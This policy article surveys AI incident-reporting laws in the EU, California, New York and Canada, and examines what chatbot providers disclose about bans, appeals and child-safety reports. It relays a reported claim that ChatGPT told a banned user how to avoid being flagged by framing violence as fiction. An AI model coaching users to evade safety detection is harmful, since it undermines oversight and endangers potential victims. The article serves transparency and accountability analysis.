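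California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include catastrophes, which the law defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They also include injuries or deaths that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline. Another California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots and requires yearly figures.

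| Rule | Who it covers | What triggers a report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers of those systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
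| EU AI Act, most capable models | Their developers | A serious incident, defined as above | Without undue delay | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | The same, plus serious security breaches involving the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A voluntary way to meet the duty above |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
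| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of similar models | Much the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | No incident needed | Yearly | First reports due from 1 July 2027 |

### One incident under several laws

Suppose a woman in Lyon spends six weeks telling a consumer chatbot about her depression. The chatbot suggests a helpline many times. Late in a very long conversation, it gives her a dangerous answer about her medication, and she spends several days in intensive care. On 3 March 2027 her brother finds the conversation and sends it to the provider, which has signed the EU code.

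If the provider has good reason to suspect that the answer contributed, its first report is due by 18 March. Updates follow at least every four weeks until the provider resolves the case, and a final report within 60 days after that. Most of what the code asks for would come from the team's records:

| What the report needs | Record it would draw on |
|---|---|
| When the incident began and ended | Time of each message |
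| Which model was involved | Model version for each reply |
| The chain of events and the harmful output | Prompts, responses, system prompt and memory |
| What the provider did | Refusals, model switches and reviewers' decisions |
| The underlying cause | Classifier scores, which show whether the software missed the danger or nobody acted on its flags |
| Signs of similar cases | A search of other accounts for near misses |

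The code makes companies keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but that might not help if she had deleted the conversation and her brother had complained three months later.

The other duties wouldn't apply. The chatbot isn't a high-risk system, and the rules for those systems wouldn't take effect for another nine months. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover one person's hospital stay unless it followed the theft of a model or loss of control over one.

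If the woman had lived in San Francisco, none of the laws in the table would have required a report about her. SB 243 would require the operator to count how often its chatbot referred users to crisis services, but only if the chatbot qualifies as a companion. Whether a general assistant qualifies is debatable, because the definition depends partly on whether the system can meet a user's social needs.

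Readers could easily mistake that count for evidence that the safeguard works. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so his conversations alone could have added over 100 to the yearly figure reported under SB 243.

### What Canada has proposed

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, British Columbia asked for a national threshold for reporting threats to the police. Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced on 10 June 2026, did not include one. According to Geist's *Everything All At Once* (2026), the bill would instead require companies to publish "the criteria and processes, if any," that they use to decide when to notify the police about a risk of death or serious injury. They would also have to publish the number of notifications and the circumstances. A later review would recommend whether to make notification compulsory.

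Global News' *B.C. calls social media ban for kids ‘promising’* (2026) quotes the culture minister, Marc Miller, on why the bill has no such duty. He said OpenAI already had a reporting protocol and "just made an egregious human error". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that staff applied the threshold and the case fell short of it. The difference matters for the bill because publishing the rule wouldn't have helped if staff misapplied a good one, but if the rule was bad, outsiders who read it beforehand might have objected to the word "imminent".

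The words "if any" would let a company comply by saying that it had no criteria. But the bill would also create a Digital Safety Commission, which could suggest a threshold for contacting the police without another vote in Parliament. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* notes that the commission could issue guidance on when services should do so.

The bill does require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, and to direct them to a crisis service where they can reach a human being. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms wants Parliament to reject the bill. Writing for the centre, Hannaford (2026) objects that this rule requires large-scale monitoring of private conversations and that users will avoid sensitive subjects. OpenAI already looks for these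 signs, so the rule would add monitoring mainly at services that don't. The objection about users avoiding sensitive subjects is stronger, because an interruption could discourage people from seeking help, just as fear of a police report can.

None of this is law. In November the bill was still before a House of Commons committee and had yet to go to the Senate, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). HeadTopics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns* (2026) reports that Miller said on 1 December he was open to reasonable amendments. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) warns that some provisions may take years to come into force even if the bill passes quickly.

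### What the companies publish

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported 11.4 million. Two older editions, Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), make it possible to compare two years:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
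|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in half a year, and as with police referrals, the total doesn't show why. A few huge networks of automated accounts could explain much of the rise. The totals also include people banned for breaking Anthropic's terms of service or for signing up from a country where Claude isn't available. Without a breakdown by reason, readers can't tell how many bans were for serious misuse, such as planning an attack.

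The share of successful appeals tripled at the same time. The larger wave of bans may have caught more innocent users, or Anthropic's staff may have become more willing to admit mistakes. Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes if every wrongly banned user appealed, and about 1.2 million if the 11 million accounts that didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those that did. The true number is probably in between, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but the range is too wide to show whether the team is careful.

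Anthropic's child safety figures are more useful because they separate the methods of detection. Of the 15,079 reports it sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018, or about 13 per cent, from a classifier that looks for new material. The previous edition's figure of 5,005 counts pieces of content rather than reports, so the two totals can't be compared directly. OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or image, so report totals don't show how many people were reported.

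Threat reports describe cases in detail. In February 2026 OpenAI described bans on accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) presents some of the cases the company found between December 2025 and August 2026. Other companies can learn what to look for from these reports. But the companies choose which cases to publish, and undetected operations can't appear, so the reports don't show how much of the misuse a team catches.

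OpenAI's Community Safety Report could fill some of these gaps. The company plans to publish it every six months, starting with a report covering July to December 2026, and promises anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't listed the measures it will include. The company hasn't promised to publish referrals by country, the number of chats its software ends, or the error rate of its age estimates.

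### What would let an outsider judge a team

The Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account was banned, which would count as a success in a tally of bans. *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, a Canadian Press report carried by Narcity, relays a claim by the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT told her, on her second account, how to "never get flagged again" by presenting violence as fiction. OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment on the magazine's article. If the claim is true, the model helped a banned user avoid detection, and a total of bans would not show this.

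Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, argues that Parliament should make companies test their safeguards, document serious failures and report whether changes actually reduce harm. Five measures would go a long way towards that, although a company could make each of them look better than it should:

| Measure | What an outsider would learn | How a company could flatter it |
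|---|---|---|
| Estimated recall | How much serious misuse the team misses | Look for missed cases only where classifiers already work well |
| Precision at each stage | How many innocent people the software flags and staff ban | Flag only the most obvious cases |
| Time to action | Whether help or a ban comes soon enough | Start the clock when a reviewer opens the case |
| Share of appeals that succeed | Whether staff correct their mistakes | Reject valid appeals |
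| Results by language and type of harm | Who gets worse protection | Combine weak categories with strong ones |

A company should publish recall and precision together, and explain how it made the estimates, including how many unflagged conversations it checked.

Averages can hide the worst results. Suppose a service has 1,000 serious cases, 900 in English and 100 in Tagalog. If its software catches 90 per cent of the English cases and 40 per cent of the Tagalog ones, it catches 85 per cent overall. Response times have the same problem. The typical wait can be 20 minutes even if one urgent case in 20 waits all weekend.

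The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* covers both detection by software and reports from users, but only for certain features of Claude.ai. The law was written for services that host or search for other people's content, so it applies poorly to ordinary private conversations with a chatbot.

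### Why companies hold figures back

Some secrecy protects users. If a company announced that it caught only 40 per cent of serious cases in Tagalog, abusers would start writing in Tagalog. The company could give that figure to a regulator at once and publish it after fixing the problem.

Readers can also identify people from small numbers. If OpenAI reported one referral in a small country and local newspapers had covered one arrest, readers could guess who had been referred. Combining the figures for small countries or waiting a year to publish them would remove most of this risk.

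Comparisons between companies can mislead even when every figure is accurate. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists about eight times as many reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026 as Anthropic sent in the same period. That difference may only reflect the companies' sizes and how people use their products. A company that barely searched for material to report would look best, because it would find the least.

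These are good reasons to withhold detection thresholds and explain figures carefully, but not to withhold the error rate among past bans. Knowing that 5 per cent of bans were mistakes wouldn't help anyone evade a classifier.

Companies also have an incentive to stay silent because what they disclose could be used against them in court. DLA Piper points out that the safety plans required by Bill C-34 could help plaintiffs bring class actions if the measures in those plans prove inadequate. If a company reports that it misses half of all suicidal users, plaintiffs might quote that number, but they would have no such number for a competitor that never measured its recall. Regulators could reduce this advantage by requiring every large provider to measure the same things.

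### Who can check from outside

Outsiders can learn something by posing as users. A research group could open 100 test accounts, follow scripts that should trigger a parental alert, and record how many alerts arrive and how long they take. Such tests can produce findings like Common Sense Media's about late and missing alerts. But new accounts have no real history, and the testers can't see how often the software raises false alarms about genuine teenagers.

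Researchers have had some access to internal data. The groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR that used Clio could study what people discussed with Claude, but not whether reviewers had banned the right accounts. The UK's AISI tested how Astra behaves, which doesn't show whether bans were correct either. The office of Canada's AI minister says that the Canadian AI Safety Institute is reviewing OpenAI's practices and that it is too early to call the company's changes sufficient.

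The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* would go further: the new commission would audit services for compliance and could accredit researchers to use companies' data under conditions on confidentiality and security. Hannaford objects that the commission's inspectors could demand information without a warrant. That is a serious worry if the information includes identifiable chats, so inspectors should start with decisions and scores and read only a limited sample of conversations.

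A useful sample needn't be large. Suppose an auditor re-reads 400 bans chosen at random and finds 20 mistakes. The error rate is about 5 per cent, give or take 2 percentage points, whether the company banned 10,000 accounts or 11 million. At half an hour per case, the work takes 200 hours. The auditor would need to choose the cases, because a company that chose them could leave out its worst decisions. The auditor could also re-read a sample of dismissed flags.

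A company that deletes dismissed conversations after 30 days would have to set aside a random sample for the audit, and so keep some innocent people's messages for longer. Under the private monitoring arrangements for businesses, an auditor would have to ask the customers for the transcripts, and those who had misused the model would have a strong reason to refuse.
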